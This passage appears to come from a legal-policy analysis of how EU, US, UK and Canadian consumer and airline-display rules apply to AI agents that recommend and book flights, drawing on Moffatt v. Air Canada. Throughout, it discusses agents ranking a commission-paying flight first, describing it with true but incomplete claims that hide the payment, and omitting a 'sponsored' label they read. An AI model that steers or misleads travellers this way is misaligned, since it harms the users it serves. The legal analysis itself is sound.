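Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to describe in their terms the main criteria their recommendation systems use, and any options for changing them. An online platform is a service that stores information for its users and makes it public, such as a marketplace. A booking site that hosts sellers' listings may qualify, but a chatbot that fetches fares for one person fits the definition poorly. Even where Article 27 applies, the user gets only a general description, such as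 "We consider price, convenience and commercial factors", which wouldn't explain what happened to B.

Airline reservation systems have had their own code of conduct since 1989. The current version, Regulation 80/2009, requires them to show flights neutrally to travel agents. It therefore applies more clearly to the list of fares an AI agent may receive from such a system than to what the AI agent does with that list.

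The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on multimodal booking* (2026) would replace the code and extend neutral display to consumer booking services that sell or link to the tickets of at least two operators. These services would have to rank flights by default on criteria such as final price, travel time or emissions. Airlines could still pay them commission, but it could no longer put C first by default. A service could give an airline more prominence in return for payment only if the user asked to see offers ranked that way, and it would have to label those offers and describe how the payment affected the ranking.

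The proposal would also ban ranking by anything related to the airline's identity unless the user explicitly requires it. An inferred preference is not an explicit requirement, so B would probably lose its points for the familiar airline, although it would still win without them. In a closer case, whether the ranking was legal could depend on the source recorded beside each preference.

The proposal would exempt small and medium-sized companies, which might cover many travel start-ups. It would also exempt online search engines, but it's unclear how the rules would treat a search company's conversational assistant that compares fares. BILL (2026), a legislation tracker, listed the proposal at its first reading on 8 June 2026, with no date set for the rules to start to apply. The 2009 code remains in force until a replacement repeals it.

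### Airline display rules in the United States

The US Department of Transportation's rule on biased displays is closer to the flight example. According to eCFR's *Electronic Airline Information Systems* (2016), it applies to airlines and ticket agents whose systems combine the flights of more than one airline for sale in the United States. They must display the flights that best meet the user's selected criteria at least as prominently as any others. If the system also directly or indirectly favours flights because of the airline, the company must put a notice at the top of every set of results.

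The agent would break the first requirement if it placed C above B, since B is better on everything the user asked for. The commission would probably also trigger the notice, because the site favours C for a payment tied to its airline. But the company only has to say that the flights are not in neutral order and that certain airlines get preferential treatment. It doesn't have to name the airline or mention money. eCFR's *Minimum disclosure requirements for biased displays* shows that the notice requirement was still in the code on 6 August 2026.

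The rule makes exceptions for factors the user selects and for corporate travel contracts. An airline preference inferred from past trips fits neither exception, so on a plain reading an agent that adds points for B's airline should also show the notice. A traveller might reasonably be surprised that their own booking history triggers the same notice as a commission.

The notice requirement covers displays that include more than one airline, so it might not apply to an agent that shows only C, although the user has even less chance of noticing B. The duty to show the best matches prominently still seems to apply, but officials wrote this rule for lists and tables of flights. How it works in a conversation is untested, as is whether a company that offers a general-purpose assistant counts as a ticket agent.

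Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act is broader and bans unfair or deceptive business practices, including omissions that would mislead a reasonable customer about something important. An agent that recommends C as "nonstop and lands earliest" while hiding the commission could fall under this ban. The Act exempts airlines, which it leaves to the Department of Transportation, but it has no such general exemption for AI companies or booking sites. Travellers can't sue under Section 5, so they depend on the Commission to enforce it.

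### The UK's guidance on agents

The most specific official advice on this situation is *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority. It says that businesses are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as they are for an employee, even if another company built the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

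In one of the CMA's examples, an agent asks customers for their preferences and recommends the cheapest matching deals. The business should disclose how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranks results and any links with suppliers. For flight C, that means disclosing the commission and whether the agent searched only this site's fares. The law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that the guidance isn't legally binding, although the consumer law behind it is.

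The CMA also wants someone with suitable experience to regularly review how the agent answers customers. It doesn't prescribe a log, but the reviewer would probably need saved conversations. A reviewer with only the conversations would see that C is nonstop and lands earliest, and might find nothing wrong.

### Why a saved answer matters in a dispute

The Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Civil Resolution Tribunal, 2024) shows how records can help a customer. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. According to another page on the site, they could not, and Air Canada refused the refund.

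Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

Air Canada lost two further points because it did not produce records. It relied on its contract terms but never submitted the relevant part, so that defence failed. The refund depended on the reduced fare, which Moffatt knew only from a phone call in which an employee put it at about $380. Air Canada was best placed to prove the real fare but offered no evidence, so the tribunal inferred that it had nothing to contradict the figure and accepted it.

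The buyer of flight C would have a harder case. Air Canada's chatbot gave wrong information, but a screenshot of "nonstop and lands earliest" contains two true statements. To show that the agent's reply was misleading, the buyer would need evidence of the commission and its effect, which the company holds. If the company refused to produce a decision record, a tribunal might infer that the record would hurt its case, but a company that had never made one could say so. A careless company could therefore be better off than one that keeps good records, unless the law requires the record.

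*Moffatt* is also a small-claims decision from British Columbia and doesn't bind courts elsewhere. It is persuasive mainly because it relies on the ordinary principle that a business is responsible for what it tells its customers.

### When the agent belongs to the buyer

The law is least settled when buyers use their own agent, such as an assistant they subscribe to or a program running on their own computer, because most of these rules are aimed at companies that sell travel or display it to customers.

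Suppose the booking site marks C as "sponsored" on its page. The traveller's own assistant reads the page and picks C but doesn't mention the label, an omission agents often made in the sponsored-flight experiments. The site can say that it disclosed the payment, and the assistant's provider can say that it received no commission and sells no flights. Both may be right, but the traveller still hasn't learned of the payment. It's untested whether a site meets its duty to inform a consumer by showing a label that only software reads.

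The assistant's provider sells a service to its own customers, so consumer law against misleading them should apply to that service, and the GDPR should apply to the personal data the provider controls. If the provider takes a share of each booking, it more closely resembles a booking site, and the case for applying the disclosure rules becomes much stronger. Someone who runs the software entirely on their own computer for a private trip may have no company to ask for an explanation, because the GDPR exempts purely personal activity.

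Responsibility for a bad purchase is just as uncertain. The tribunal in *Moffatt* held Air Canada responsible because the chatbot was part of its website. By the same reasoning, an airline could argue that the assistant is the user's tool, so the user is bound by its purchase of C. The user would then have to claim the €40 from the assistant's provider, whose terms may limit what it owes. The outcome could depend on whether the agent exceeded its instructions, which it didn't do by buying C, because C meets both of the user's limits.
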